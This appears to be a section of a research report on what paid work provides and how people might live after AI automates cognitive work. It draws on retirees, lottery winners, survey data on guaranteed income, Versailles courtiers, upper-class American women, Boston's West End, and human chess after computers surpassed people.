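Retirees can find some of what they miss about work in other activities. Older people who volunteer for as little as an hour a week tend to be healthier and more satisfied, with little further gain beyond two hours. The benefits are greater when they do a variety of things and feel appreciated. People who are already healthy and sociable are more likely to volunteer, which may explain part of the difference. Grandparents who occasionally look after their grandchildren tend to have better mental health, but being the main carer often causes stress, especially for grandfathers.

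If an hour or two a week is enough, replacing what people get from a job would be much easier than finding them another forty hours of activity. But retirees have had careers. They can still call themselves teachers or electricians, and people don't expect them to be at work. A 25-year-old who had never had a job would have no former occupation to identify with.

Studying unemployed people as they reach retirement age is one way to test how much other people's expectations matter. In Germany, their satisfaction rose. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when unemployed people passed their country's early retirement age, although their government payments did not rise significantly and they did not socialise more.

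Chan and colleagues conclude that able-bodied adults without a job face a penalty that disappears once they are old enough to be called retired. This is probably the main explanation, but people may also be relieved to stop applying for jobs they won't get. Both explanations are encouraging for an automated economy, because a government could stop requiring people to look for work that does not exist, though it would be harder to change what other people think of them.

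### What workers say they would do

In *What is Work For?* (2026), Julian Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July. Respondents with jobs considered a guaranteed income that they would get only if they quit. The offers rose from 60% to 120% of their current pay in steps of 10 points, and respondents would keep benefits such as health insurance.

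A slight majority would leave for 80% of their pay or less, and about 75% would leave for 100%, but 20% refused even 120%. The share who refused was almost the same among people with low and high incomes. It was highest in India, at 29%, but the online sample there was mostly graduates in office jobs.

Jacobs also sorted workers by what they valued most about their jobs. The last two columns come from a separate question about what they would do if they lost their job and received a basic income. People could choose several activities:

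| What they value most | Share of workers | Refuse 120% of pay | Would seek paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | 33% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | 39% | 46% |
| Company and belonging | 23% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 17% | 55% | 45% |

Among those who worked mainly for pay, 79% would spend time on leisure or travel. People who cared most about status accepted the lowest offers. Jacobs suggests that some would use the income to look for a more prestigious job or start a company, which would not be possible if AI did those jobs too.

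The survey probably understates how many people work mainly for money. About a third of the workers in the table rated two or three motives equally highly. Jacobs broke these ties in favour of whichever motive was rarer at that level. As a result, many people who cared just as much about pay appear in another row.

Jacobs argues that a basic income may be necessary after automation but would not make up for everything people lose. The paper's own formula, in simplified form, makes it possible to check this:

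payment needed to leave = current pay + value of the job's other benefits − value of the same benefits outside the job

If someone earning $50,000 a year would leave their job for $40,000 a year, then, pay aside, they must value being out of the job at $10,000 a year more than being in it. By this measure, most workers expect to be better off without their current jobs as long as they keep most of the pay. Even people who worked for purpose wanted only slightly more to leave than those who worked for money. Jacobs estimates the difference at about 2% to 6% of pay, or $1,110 to $3,462 a year for an American earning $60,000.

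So the survey supports Jacobs's conclusion for a substantial minority but suggests the opposite for most people. The question was about leaving one job while other jobs still existed, so some people who accepted 70% of their pay may have planned to take the money and work somewhere else.

### Why their answers differ from what winners did

Three-quarters of workers in Jacobs's survey said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their current pay, but at least 85% of lottery winners stay in theirs. Much of the gap arises because lottery winners get their wages on top of the prize, while Jacobs's respondents would lose the guaranteed income if they kept working. At 100% of pay, the respondents would be working for nothing. The survey question is therefore the better test of whether people value work apart from the money, even though nobody had to act on the answer.

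American workers' predictions about whether they would stop working after winning $10 million may not be far wrong. When Gallup asked them, 31% said they would stop, down from between 39% and 44% in earlier polls. Only 14.5% of the winners in Ohio and Iowa had actually stopped, but their average prize was much smaller than $10 million. Those who did stop had won about $10 million on average.

Jacobs warns that respondents could exaggerate how attached they are to their jobs, since they give up nothing by refusing imaginary money. They could just as easily exaggerate how glad they would be to leave, because someone who has had a bad week at work may picture a long holiday rather than the next thirty years.

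There is more reason to doubt the surveyed workers' plans for the time. About half said they would volunteer or care for others, but the people who received $1,000 a month used most of their extra time for leisure. They had gained only about an hour a week, hardly enough to reorganise their lives, but a government still should not count on volunteers to staff its care homes.

### Is an income enough?

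In their September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues identify three things that affect how well people live without work: whether they chose it and still control their lives, whether they have other sources of what a job provides, and how their society treats people without jobs, including how well it supports them financially.

Choice also matters outside retirement. In a study of American mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job coped worst, even compared with mothers who worked because they needed the money and would rather have been at home. Control over money matters too. Wives with their own earnings find it easier to leave an unhappy marriage, while those who depend on their husbands risk poverty if the marriage ends. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by an average of 45% and men's by 21%.

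From this, Chan and colleagues conclude that income payments alone would fall well short. All four work at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build this AI. Jacobs is at Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey, and thanks Chan for comments on it. Both papers include a disclaimer that their views are not necessarily the company's. Their findings may well be right, but given these ties, the two papers should not count as independent confirmations of the same idea.

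The review also leaves out studies of basic income, on the grounds that most recipients still work and the studies already get a lot of attention. Its case against relying on such payments is therefore an inference from other groups. Two experiments give that case some support. In the OpenResearch trial, the improvement in mental health did not last, and in the refugee camps, work helped much more than cash. Lottery winners are evidence against it, because money made them more satisfied for over a decade.

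Retirees are the hardest group to fit with the claim. A state pension is a regular payment to people who don't work, and most people who live on one are content. They find hobbies, friends and voluntary work, usually without a government programme. Chan and colleagues would answer that retirees have all three advantages, because most chose to stop working, have other things to do and face no disapproval. That is true, but the pension makes much of this possible. Without it, many would have to keep working or depend on their children.

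How the money is paid may matter as much as the amount. A person can have a similar income on unemployment benefits at 62 and on a pension at 63, yet feel much better on the pension. A basic income paid to everyone by right might feel more like a pension than like unemployment relief. Chan and colleagues accept that it might help more in a society where adults were less expected to work. Their worry about dependence is partly about who controls the payments, and giving people shares would partly address that.

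People would find it harder to choose whether to work once employers no longer wanted them. A government could send every adult a generous pension, but most adults could choose to work only if the government also created jobs, as the employment service did in Marienthal.

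## Courtiers at Versailles

Lottery winners and retirees live among people who work, and may owe some of their habits to a society organised around jobs. In a 2026 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier looks at eighteenth-century aristocrats, who mostly kept company with each other. They didn't work for wages or expect work to give their lives meaning, and they got land and money through their connections. Court life under absolute monarchs is the closest thing to a purely relational world that Collier knows of, and Collier finds it petty and stifling.

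Keynes also treated the rich as an early example of life without the need to work, but he gave only his impression of them. Aristocrats left thousands of pages about how they spent their time.

### Rank, lawsuits and attendance

Collier relies mainly on the duc de Saint-Simon, who came to Versailles in 1691, aged about 16. According to History Today's *Gossip or Chronicler?*, he retired from court in 1723 and published nothing in his lifetime.

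*The Memoirs of Louis XIV., Volume 1* describes a lawsuit that began when Saint-Simon was still a teenager. The duc de Luxembourg, a celebrated general, ranked eighteenth among the peers of France and wanted to be second, ahead of Saint-Simon and sixteen other dukes. He based his claim on a title from 1581. It had passed to a man shut up in a Paris asylum and to a nun, and Luxembourg got both of them out so that they could sign it over to him. The playwright Racine polished his pleadings. Seven or eight of the opposing dukes met every week to instruct their lawyers. They believed the presiding judge was biased, so they served a summons on one of his relatives, which disqualified him and delayed the case until the following year.

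Saint-Simon and Luxembourg stopped greeting each other in the galleries of Versailles. France was at war, and when Saint-Simon's regiment received orders to join Luxembourg's army, he asked the king for a transfer, and the king sent him to Germany.

He looked for a wife in much the same spirit. He had no close relatives apart from his mother, which he thought a serious handicap in a country where connections mattered much. So he asked the duc de Beauvilliers for one of his daughters, whom he had never seen, explaining that it was her parents who had charmed him. Beauvilliers refused, with great affection on both sides.

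Saint-Simon, in *The Court of Louis XIV*, also explains why people stayed at Versailles. The king noticed who was missing from meals, the gardens and the ceremonies when he got up and went to bed. Regular residents had to explain an absence. If someone asked for a favour on behalf of a noble who rarely came, the king would reply, "I do not know him". He kept spies and could ruin a man without the man ever learning why.

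Louis didn't have enough real favours to keep everyone eager, so he invented others. Each night he named a courtier to hold his candlestick as he went to bed. He chose in advance who would join his excursions, which pleased some people and snubbed the rest.

Catherine the Great was much more open-minded than Saint-Simon and admired Voltaire, whom he despised. According to Random House's *The Memoirs of Catherine the Great*, she came to Russia in 1744, aged fourteen, to marry the empress's nephew, and seized the throne from him in 1762. Collier finds the same preoccupations in her memoirs as in Saint-Simon's: who had spoken to whom, who was having an affair, and who might have offended the empress. But Catherine needed to follow the gossip, because her safety and her chances of ruling depended on it.

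### What people talked about in the salons

In *The Kingdom of Politesse*, the historian Antoine Lilti describes the Paris salons as places of elite leisure with close ties to the court. He thinks their better reputation, as places where aristocrats discussed philosophy with the leading writers of the Enlightenment, is largely a myth. One hostess, Madame du Deffand, listed about a hundred visitors in 1779. Nearly all belonged to the high nobility, and the list included three men of letters and one member of the Academy of Sciences.

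Fame didn't make a writer the equal of a noble. In one story that Lilti repeats, a doctor enters Madame du Deffand's salon, offers her his "most humble respect" and greets two well-born guests almost as elaborately. He says only "Hello, Monsieur" to d'Alembert, one of the best mathematicians in Europe.

According to Kale's (2006) review of *Le monde des salons*, Lilti holds that people went to salons to escape the boredom of idleness, and that high society was most interested in news about itself. Guests discussed politics too, but mainly as rumour and intrigue. Collier goes a little further, describing salon conversation as overwhelmingly political gossip. Nobody recorded these conversations as they happened, so we can't measure how much of the talk was political gossip. Guests also gambled, listened to music, put on plays and watched scientific demonstrations.

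A review of *The World of the Salons*, the English edition of Lilti's book, objects that he relies on anecdotes, memoirs and novels for most of his argument after warning readers about them. His lists of who attended are harder to dismiss, but they don't record what anyone said.

### Why the king gained from ceremony

The sociologist Norbert Elias wrote most of *The Court Society* in the early 1930s and published it in 1969. He wanted to know how French kings had gained control over nobles who once commanded their own troops. Many of those nobles had joined the Fronde, a series of revolts that broke out while Louis XIV was a child. The University of Oregon's *Norbert Elias, The Court Society* summarises his argument that after the Fronde's defeat, the nobles depended on the king for income and prestige. The king handed out both at court, so they had to be there.

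An invented example shows why they couldn't easily refuse. Suppose ten nobles each have an equal chance of a pension worth 10,000 livres a year. Attending court costs 600. If only some of them attend, the king chooses among those. Each noble can expect, on average:

| | The other nine stay at home | The other nine attend |
|---|---|---|
| He stays at home | 1,000 | 0 |
| He attends | 9,400 | 400 |

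Each courtier is better off attending, whatever the others do. So all ten attend and gain 400 each, when they could have had 1,000 each if they had all stayed at home. The king pays no more than before and gets ten attentive courtiers. Because each sees the other nine as the obstacle, they are unlikely to organise another revolt.

Fear of losing what they already had could make nobles spend far more. If a noble would also lose an existing pension of 2,000 by staying away, he would attend even at a cost of 2,500, and end up 1,500 a year poorer than before the competition began. Saint-Simon thought Louis deliberately made expensive clothes, carriages, feasts and card games fashionable so that courtiers would live beyond their incomes until they needed his money.

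Etiquette became compulsory in a similar way. Each small duty, such as handing the king his shirt, was somebody's privilege and proof of rank. Anyone who gave one up would fall behind whoever kept theirs. Elias retells a story about Marie Antoinette, who stood undressed and shivering one winter morning because ladies of higher and higher rank kept arriving, each with a better right to hand her the shift. *The Court Society* describes even the king as trapped by the ceremonial. He couldn't drop a ritual without taking a privilege from the people who had a part in it.

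The historian Jeroen Duindam has two main objections to Elias's account. First, most nobles who served in a royal household also held political office, so the court confined them less than Elias thought (Duindam 2018, *The Court as a Meeting Point*). Second, the system needed an exceptionally shrewd king, and hereditary succession can't reliably supply one. Many kings left ruling to advisers and servants.

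### Leisure as a display of rank

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen explained aristocratic idleness without reference to a king. He argued that wealth earns respect only if other people can see it. Someone who visibly does nothing useful must be rich enough not to work. Since most leisure takes place out of sight, people also display what they learned during it, such as dead languages, elaborate manners or how to breed racehorses. These accomplishments impress people because they take years to acquire and earn no money. A rich man can show still more wealth by keeping servants who have little to do.

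Elias thought Veblen had judged other societies by the standards of middle-class America. Costly display was an obligation of rank for a duke at Versailles. In *Ostentation in Comparative Perspective*, Daloz (2003) reports that Elias also claimed people in industrial societies can keep great prestige without showing off their wealth. Daloz thinks this is often true but too general.

If Veblen is right, idleness should lose its appeal as a status symbol after full automation. A duke's free time set him apart because peasants had to plough. If nobody had to work, free time would no longer be a sign of rank. People might still admire a difficult accomplishment, but as evidence of talent or persistence rather than money.

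### Idleness or dependence?

Collier acknowledges that courtiers were born into centuries-old feudal institutions, and that a modern society would start from a much saner position. A more basic problem with treating courtiers as people without work is that many of them got their income by seeking favour. In that respect, Versailles resembled a labour market with a single employer. A courtier who saw the king smile at a rival learned something about who might get the next regiment or pension.

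Other groups in this report help to separate the effects of idleness from those of dependence. Retirees have as much free time as dukes did, but nobody can cut off one pensioner for missing a social event, and most live contentedly without anything like court intrigue. In Marienthal, where officials could stop a family's relief, unfounded accusations against neighbours became much more common after the mill closed. Both cases fit the idea that people watch and denounce each other more when someone else controls their income, but they don't prove it, because pensioners and unemployed weavers differ from dukes in many other ways.

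Collier provides another argument for this view. Adam Smith and other eighteenth-century Scottish thinkers believed that commercial society made real friendship possible. When people needed allies and relatives to survive, every relationship was partly a transaction. Once they could support themselves, they could choose friends because they liked them. An income people received by right should have the same effect as a wage.

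Collier would reply that people need respect as well as money. If they could get respect only from their own circle, they would still depend on that circle. That worry is reasonable, and a monthly payment wouldn't remove it. But someone with a secure income can leave one group and look for another, which a noble who was in debt and had only one king to turn to couldn't do.

According to *Status Interaction during the Reign of Louis XIV* (2014), similar contests over rank took place in city-states, local communities and colonial America. Dependence on a king therefore can't explain all such rivalry. Idleness can't be the whole explanation either, because many of the people involved must have had plenty to do.

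The memoirs are also a poor sample of noble life. Most French nobles never lived at court, and those who were content managing an estate had less reason to write about intrigue. Elias is also not fully independent support for Saint-Simon. In *Vienna and Versailles*, Duindam (2005) argues that Saint-Simon's bleak picture of the court became standard largely because of Elias. Duindam thinks courts often protected noble power, which Saint-Simon, a duke with a grievance, was unlikely to emphasise.

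### People with private means who worked

Saint-Simon is partly a counterexample. Collier exaggerates in writing that he spent most of his life in litigation over rank. According to Catholic Answers' *Louis de Rouvroy Saint-Simon* (2019), he served in the army until 1702, sat on the council that governed for the young Louis XV, and went to Madrid as ambassador. The introduction to *Selections from Saint-Simon* describes the memoirs as the serious business of his whole life. He began them in an army camp and was still writing them decades later, with no prospect of payment.

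Some people with private incomes did far more important work. Robert Boyle, a son of the Earl of Cork, used money from Irish estates to pay for laboratories and assistants, and in 1662 he published the law relating the pressure and volume of a gas. Henry Cavendish, the grandson of two dukes, identified hydrogen as a distinct gas and, in his sixties, measured the density of the Earth. He left much of his research on electricity unpublished, so he is unlikely to have done it for admiration.

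Charles Darwin is the most informative case, because he described how money affected him. In his autobiography, he recalled realising as a student that his father would leave him enough to live on, which stopped him from making much effort to learn medicine. But he went on to spend eight years studying barnacles, and he credited his scientific success partly to "ample leisure from not having to earn my own bread".

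Nobody knows how common such people were, because we remember the heirs who discovered something but not those who hunted, gambled or tried science and failed. The available evidence suggests they were a minority. Charles Babbage complained in 1830 that most fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific body, had never contributed a paper to its journal. These were people who had chosen to join, but many had professions, so this doesn't show what the idle rich did. Lilti quotes the French critic La Harpe as saying that men of letters very rarely had fortunes. Much of the serious writing in France came from people who needed patrons. But Lilti also notes that well-off people in the provinces joined scholars in local academies to advance knowledge.

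How people used their income and curiosity depended partly on what their circle respected. High society mocked women who published, calling them *femmes savantes*, or learned ladies, so the best-known salon hostesses took care to seem unambitious. When asked about two authors, Madame Geoffrin said she would never read either but guessed that the one with better manners wrote better books. A woman with Darwin's income and curiosity would have had to give up some of her standing to use them as he did.

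Scholars such as Boyle and Darwin show that a secure income can free people for years of hard work. But they were working on problems that nobody had solved. After full cognitive automation, an AI could solve such problems first, and we can't tell from these scholars' lives whether they would have kept working in that case.

### What would carry over

French peasants paid for the court. The chapter headings of Saint-Simon's memoirs for the winter of 1708–09 list famine, new taxes, forced labour and a bread riot. Machines could support a whole population in comfort without anyone going hungry to pay for it, so this part of the comparison need not apply.

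Gossip and competition for rank would probably continue after AI automates cognitive work, since busy people engage in them as well as idle ones. So would honours that cost almost nothing to grant. Holding a candlestick at Versailles was an honour because the king chose who did it, and any admired host could create a similar one. More machines wouldn't make such honours less scarce, because they are worth having only if most people don't get them.

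The spying, the ruinous spending and the compulsory attendance at Versailles depended largely on the king's control of people's income. An equal payment set by law would give nobody a reason to flatter the person who paid it. The government could still cut the payment, as Alaska has cut its dividend, but everyone would lose the same amount and would do better to organise than to compete for favour. If instead one owner of machines could choose which of ninety-nine people to buy services from, those people would have much the same reason as Louis XIV's courtiers to turn up every morning.

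## Upper-class women and a working-class district in America

Collier's other two examples come from twentieth-century America, where no king controlled people's incomes. Collier draws the first from *Women of the Upper Class* (1984), for which the sociologist Ostrander interviewed rich women in an unnamed Midwestern city. The second is the West End, an Italian-American district of Boston, shortly before the city demolished it. The women had plenty of money and almost no paid work, while the West Enders had little money and jobs they didn't think much about. Collier believes the two groups had surprisingly similar social lives.

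### Volunteers on the board

Only one of the women in Ostrander's study had a job, and none had grown up expecting to need one. All their husbands worked, though some only managed the family's money. The women gave dinners, supported their husbands and made sure their children met suitable people to marry. They still had a lot of free time, especially once their children were at boarding school, and spent most of it volunteering.

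The upper-class women sat on the boards of the opera, the symphony, hospitals and charities, where they mainly raised money. They were good at this because they knew the other rich people in the city. Most enjoyed the work. It gave them responsibilities they were not qualified to hold in a paid profession, and they could still arrange their days around their families. About a third disliked it but did it anyway, and all of them felt they had to give something back for their position.

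Few of the women seemed to care whether they achieved anything. One told Ostrander that she got her satisfaction from "that illusion of being useful", and another said that much of what she did was "busy work". Collier finds this disturbing. But the money they helped raise presumably did pay for operas and hospital equipment, and plenty of people with salaries say similar things about their jobs.

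The remarks also bear on whether people would value a job they knew to be unnecessary, a question the job programme in Marienthal left open. Some of these women apparently valued such a job. But a seat on the opera's board was a mark of high rank in their city, and a government could not give everyone high rank.

Ostrander argues that volunteering helped keep the women apart from people below them. Many of them did not want the charities' clients or paid managers to have too much say. They all belonged to the same few clubs. One woman, who came from an equally rich family in another city, still called herself an outsider 20 years after marrying into one of the oldest local families.

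Granovetter (1983), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, suggests why rich families put so much effort into clubs. People tend to make friends with people like themselves, but members of a small group find this harder. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 500,000 residents belong to its old rich families. If their children met people at random, only about one in 500 of the people they met would come from the same circle. The families need private clubs and schools to keep their friendships and marriages within that circle.

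The textbook chapter *Social Class and Families* cites a study of wedding announcements in the *New York Times* between 1962 and 1972. 70% of the men and 84% of the women had attended private schools, and 52% of the men had attended an Ivy League university. These couples were hardly typical, but the figures suggest how parents could influence a marriage without arranging it.

Clubs could also turn people away directly. *Betty Ann Tittle Tattle Reproduces the Upper Class*, a thesis on Kansas City between 1924 and 1934, quotes a joke from a local magazine about two women kissing at a tea party. One wants to join a bridge club, and the other plans to blackball her.

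The women's class may explain their clubs, but their sex may explain much else about how they lived. Ostrander concluded that they were powerful in their city but subservient to their husbands and to their duty to raise children. According to *Social Class and Families*, companies expected an executive's wife to host dinners, attend charity events, befriend the other wives and move to another city if necessary. Hanna Papanek called this the "two-person career". On this view, some of the women's leisure was unpaid work for their husbands' employers.

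Ars Femina's *Women and Voluntarism* describes volunteering as an outlet for women of all classes who wanted a life outside the home. So upper-class women's volunteering may show more about what American society expected of wives than about what rich people do when they don't need to work.

Their husbands are an awkward case for Collier. They had jobs, and they lived in the same closed social world as their wives.

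### The West End

The sociologist and city planner Herbert Gans lived in the West End from October 1957 to May 1958, according to The West End Museum's *Herbert Gans*. The city had declared it a slum and was about to clear 48 acres. Gans was part of a research project on how moving people out of their homes affects their mental health, and he wanted to know what living in a slum was like. In *The Urban Villagers* (1962), he concluded that the West End wasn't a slum. The buildings were old, but most were in good condition, and there was little crime.

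Most of the men had unskilled or semi-skilled jobs that they could easily lose. *The Old Neighborhood*, Commentary's review of the book, describes work as a necessary evil for these men, who did enough of it to pay for the life they wanted. That life revolved around what Gans called the peer group. As children, West Enders spent their time with friends of the same age and sex. After they married, the group consisted mainly of brothers, sisters, cousins and in-laws. They met several times a week in somebody's flat and talked late into the night, mostly about people they knew. A man could win admiration by being good company but not by talking about his job.

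Gans found these groups as close and warm as middle-class friendships, with more people owing each other help. West Enders dreaded being without companions more than almost anything else. The West End Museum reports that they grieved for the neighbourhood after the city scattered them across Greater Boston. The West Enders are good evidence that people can get company and respect without caring about their work, although they still had jobs and their wages paid for the refreshments.

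The group also expected a great deal of conformity. Other children might bully a boy for doing well at school. Friends would make fun of a man who preferred serious television plays to boxing, and they disapproved of anyone who saved money instead of entertaining them properly. Gans thought people in the suburbs had much more freedom, though critics often mocked them for conformity.

He may have seen an unusually conformist group, because many of the people who wanted an office job and a house in the suburbs had already left. One family who had moved to a lower-middle-class town told him that people no longer visited because "they think we're rich". He also went mostly to gatherings of the first neighbours who befriended him and of their friends, so he knew some parts of the district much better than others.

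Gans had a more hopeful explanation for this behaviour than national character. The political scientist Edward Banfield had studied a village in southern Italy and argued that its people were poor because they trusted nobody outside the family. Gans thought the distrust was mostly a result of poor conditions. People whose bosses exploited them and whose politicians were corrupt had good reason to trust only their relatives, and in Boston this attitude was fading as conditions improved. He also pointed out that researchers had found similar habits in working-class groups that were not Italian. Commentary's reviewer thinks he went too far in explaining the behaviour by class rather than ethnicity, since other people looked down on West Enders for being both Italian and poor.

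If Gans is right, a secure income would make communities like the West End more open. That is better news for an automated economy than Collier's interpretation, in which people keep outsiders away because their respect comes from the group. But Ostrander's women were already financially secure and still kept outsiders away, so poverty can't be the only reason.

### Why the West End could not save itself

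The West Enders objected to losing their homes to a luxury housing development but, as e-flux's *Weak Ties* notes, never organised effective resistance. Gans thought their peer groups had made them bad at organising. Friends treated each other as equals and were suspicious of anyone who tried to lead. They also found it cold, even immoral, to put a formal rule ahead of their family. Collier adds that the district had no labour unions, parent-teacher associations or bowling leagues in which people might have learned to work with strangers.

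Granovetter thinks the problem was who knew whom. Imagine a district of 2,000 people divided into 100 groups of 20. If everyone's friends are in their own group, an organiser who wins over one group has reached 1% of the district and has to start again with the next. If each person also has one acquaintance in another group, the first 20 supporters can reach up to 20 more groups, or 400 people, and those 400 can reach most of the rest. Acquaintances also help people decide whether to trust a leader they have never met, because somebody they know can vouch for him.

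West Enders did have acquaintances, but Granovetter argues that these were usually friends of their friends. Few residents worked in the district, so their colleagues were not their neighbours. Charlestown, another working-class part of Boston, organised successfully against the city's plans. It had many local associations, and most of its men worked there. But nobody had mapped the friendships in either place, so the explanation remains a guess. The planners also deserve some blame. Commentary's reviewer says they thought mainly about the developer's profits and hardly at all about the tenants, and they might have ignored a better-organised neighbourhood as well.

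This is a serious warning for people who would live on government payments after automation. They could no longer threaten to strike, so they would have to defend their income mainly through politics, which takes cooperation among strangers. Even with plenty of close friends, they could be unable to stop a cut to their payments.

People can build wider connections without a job, however. Granovetter describes a study of five groups that suburban residents started to change local schools. Four recruited their first members mainly through acquaintances, and three of those achieved many of their aims. The fifth recruited close friends and failed. All seven founders were women with few connections to the community's established activists. Five groups are far too few to prove the theory, but these women seem to have accomplished more than some of Ostrander's board members thought they themselves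 had.

### Respect for what people do

In Collier's account, none of the courtiers, rich women or West Enders got their status from work, and all three groups were wary of outsiders and put a lot of effort into controlling how members behaved. Collier accepts that people don't need work to live meaningful lives, and that most people in history have managed without seeing work as a source of meaning, but argues that they do need a place in society and the respect of the people around them.

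If respect comes from belonging to a group, one member's disgrace damages everyone else's standing, so members have a reason to watch each other's behaviour and to be careful about whom they let in. A job gives people another way to earn respect. Customers can admire a waitress's skill without knowing her family, and she can keep their respect even if she quarrels with her cousins. Collier thinks this takes pressure off personal relationships and makes them freer.

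To show that people value this, Collier cites a Pew Research Center finding that about 85% of Americans say they are at least somewhat satisfied with their jobs. Collier also draws on *What Work Means*, for which the anthropologist Strauss collected the stories of unemployed Americans, from day labourers to corporate managers. Many had enjoyed their old jobs without making work the centre of their lives. Strauss explains in an interview (Lane and Strauss, 2024) that people called a job fun because of their colleagues, the surroundings or particular tasks. In Collier's reading, they most liked feeling competent and respected.

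Some of Collier's most vivid examples are people who missed work during the pandemic. A bartender from Las Vegas said he and others wanted to feel useful instead of getting benefits. A woman in Michigan cried for joy when she went back to her job at a visitor centre. But she also said she hated being stuck at home, and the pandemic had closed many other places she might have gone. Strauss rejects both the idea that paid work is central to a good life and the idea that it is nothing but exploitation.

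Older Americans said similar things in the 1930s, when the government paid unemployed writers to record people's life stories. *American Life Histories* (Lagakos, Michalopoulos and Voth, 2025) used human readers and AI to analyse more than 1,300 of these accounts. It found that work and contributions to the community were sources of meaning, as well as the family and close relationships that earlier research had emphasised. Collier reports that work was as prominent as family, for women as well as men, and that people took pride in their skills and in recognition from bosses and peers.

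The interviews were largely unstructured, so the writers did not force people to talk about work. But the Library of Congress explains that the editor in charge wanted life stories from a wide range of occupations, and a writer looking for a stonecutter or a circus performer probably heard a lot about stonecutting or the circus. The Depression may also have made people more likely to value having had a job. And most of the people interviewed had worked for decades, so they can't tell us where people would find meaning if they had never had the chance to work.

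### When jobs exclude people

Studs Terkel, one of the writers on that project, later interviewed people in Chicago about their jobs for his book *Working*. Many were unhappy. Both farm labourers and advertising executives complained that others treated them like robots. They often minded the boredom less than the disrespect, such as bosses spying on them or talking down to them. The happiest were skilled, felt useful and had the respect of their peers.

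Collier takes this as support, since it shows how much people want respect for their work. It also shows how often they don't get it. In *Good Jobs*, Cohen (2020) quotes Nora Watson, one of Terkel's interviewees, who said jobs "are not big enough for people". She had stopped putting any of herself into her own job and thought of it only as a source of income. Someone like her might be better off losing the job but keeping the income.

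Jobs also depend on connections more than Collier suggests. In a 1975 survey of the Philadelphia area that Granovetter cites, about 57% of employees had found their current job with significant help from someone they knew. For more than a quarter, that person was a relative. In one branch of Quebec's provincial government, 43% of staff had got their jobs through personal contacts, although the branch had tried to make its hiring as formal as possible. A man whose uncle gets him a job can still earn his colleagues' respect by doing it well, but someone without such a connection may never get the chance.

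The clearest gap in Collier's evidence is the lack of people who had earned respect at work and then had to rely on a group for it. Collier writes that when people lose impersonal forms of work, older ties return, as with Ostrander's women, but these women had never had such work. Some West Enders made the opposite move, to office jobs and the suburbs, but they had wanted a different life before they left, so we can't tell how much the jobs changed them. The best comparison is the one Gans makes between the West End and the suburbs. Suburban families cared more about their careers and conformed less, but they were also richer and better educated, and either difference could explain the result.

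### Friendship without need

Collier's last argument, citing a 1990 article by the sociologist Allan Silver, comes from Adam Smith, David Hume and Adam Ferguson, who argued that markets improved friendship by making people less dependent on allies and relatives. Smith thought the "natural sympathy" between such friends could also support a morality that applied to everyone instead of only to one's own side.

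The West End partly fits this theory. People with insecure jobs had good reason to stay on good terms with relatives who might help them through a bad month. But the theory is also about spending money, not only earning it. Someone who can buy bread from any baker doesn't have to be friends with one, and that would still be true if machines baked the bread, provided people had an income.

Collier suspects that jobs in the relational sector would go to people with the right relationships. That seems likely for a paid companion who has to keep a single rich client happy. It seems less likely for a nurse with hundreds of patients or a pianist with a large audience, because losing one person's favour would hardly affect them.

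Having several separate circles may protect people in the same way. Granovetter cites the sociologist Rose Coser, who argued that people are more independent if they deal with different people in different places. A man who embarrasses himself in front of his neighbours can keep his colleagues' respect if the two groups have never met, but if everyone he knows is acquainted, they will all soon hear about it. A job is a common way to join another circle, but a choir or a campaign to change the local schools would work as well.

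There may be a trade-off with closeness. Granovetter describes a children's psychiatric hospital in New York where about 200 staff were all on first-name terms and no cliques formed, because their teams, committees and departments overlapped. Morale was high, but staff who were related, or who were lovers outside work, deliberately avoided each other there, which West Enders would probably have hated.

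Unpaid groups, like paid jobs, differ in what earns people respect. A choir that holds auditions can admit a stranger with a good voice, and a chess club ranks its members by their results. But in the bridge club from the Kansas City joke, a good player could not get in if one member disliked her.

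## Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess and Go show whether people still admire a skill once machines are far better at it. Even grandmasters would lose to a chess program that anyone can download. A chess club can still rank its members by their results, because the rules leave little room for favouritism.

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a match. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books), Kasparov recalls that some people grieved over the result as a symbol of humanity's submission to computers. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. A later version taught itself the game and beat its predecessor 100 games to none, according to *Go grandmaster says computers cannot be defeated* (The Jakarta Post, 2019).

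Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, compares the highest chess rating any person has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882, with an estimated 3642 for Stockfish, the best program in April 2025. A standard formula converts ratings into the weaker player's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half:

expected score per game = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating difference ÷ 400))

With a rating gap of 760 points, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about 1.2 points in a hundred games, equivalent to two or three draws and no wins. This estimate is rough because people and programs earn their ratings against different opponents.

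### Players, audiences and pay

Chess has grown anyway. Chess.com, the largest chess site, reports in *The Board Report* (2026) that it has 252 million members, of whom 9.7 million use it on an average day. They played 2.6 billion games in the first three months of 2026, 14.5% more than a year earlier. People played 23 million games against each other on a single day in February, according to the site's *State of Chess* (2026). The economist Kenneth Rogoff writes in *Why human chess still survives* that computer programs and databases helped make chess a universal sport.

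Trammell noted that audiences prefer to spend money on human performers, and they also seem to prefer watching them. Chessdom reports that the 2021 world title match had up to 613,000 online viewers at once. Chessdom's *TCEC Season 10 with record breaking viewership* counts about 229,000 users over 24 days for the first stage of a leading tournament between programs. The comparison is a little unfair to the computer event, which took place in 2017, before online chess took off, and whose organisers expected more viewers for the later stages. Audiences for human events also vary, and the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which chooses the champion's challenger, peaked at 215,000 viewers, according to Stream Hatchet's *Chess Streaming Proves Its Staying Power with the Candidates Tournament 2024* (2024).

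Marginal Revolution's *Observations on computer chess spectatorship* (2010) suggests that games between chess programs attract fewer people than human games because they have little suspense and the play is so good that spectators often can't tell where the losing program went wrong.

The best chess players earn a lot. Javokhir Sindarov and the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, are playing for $2.5 million in the title match that began in November 2026. UZA's *Sindorov* (2026) reports that each win is worth $200,000 and that even the loser of a close match would get $1.2 million.

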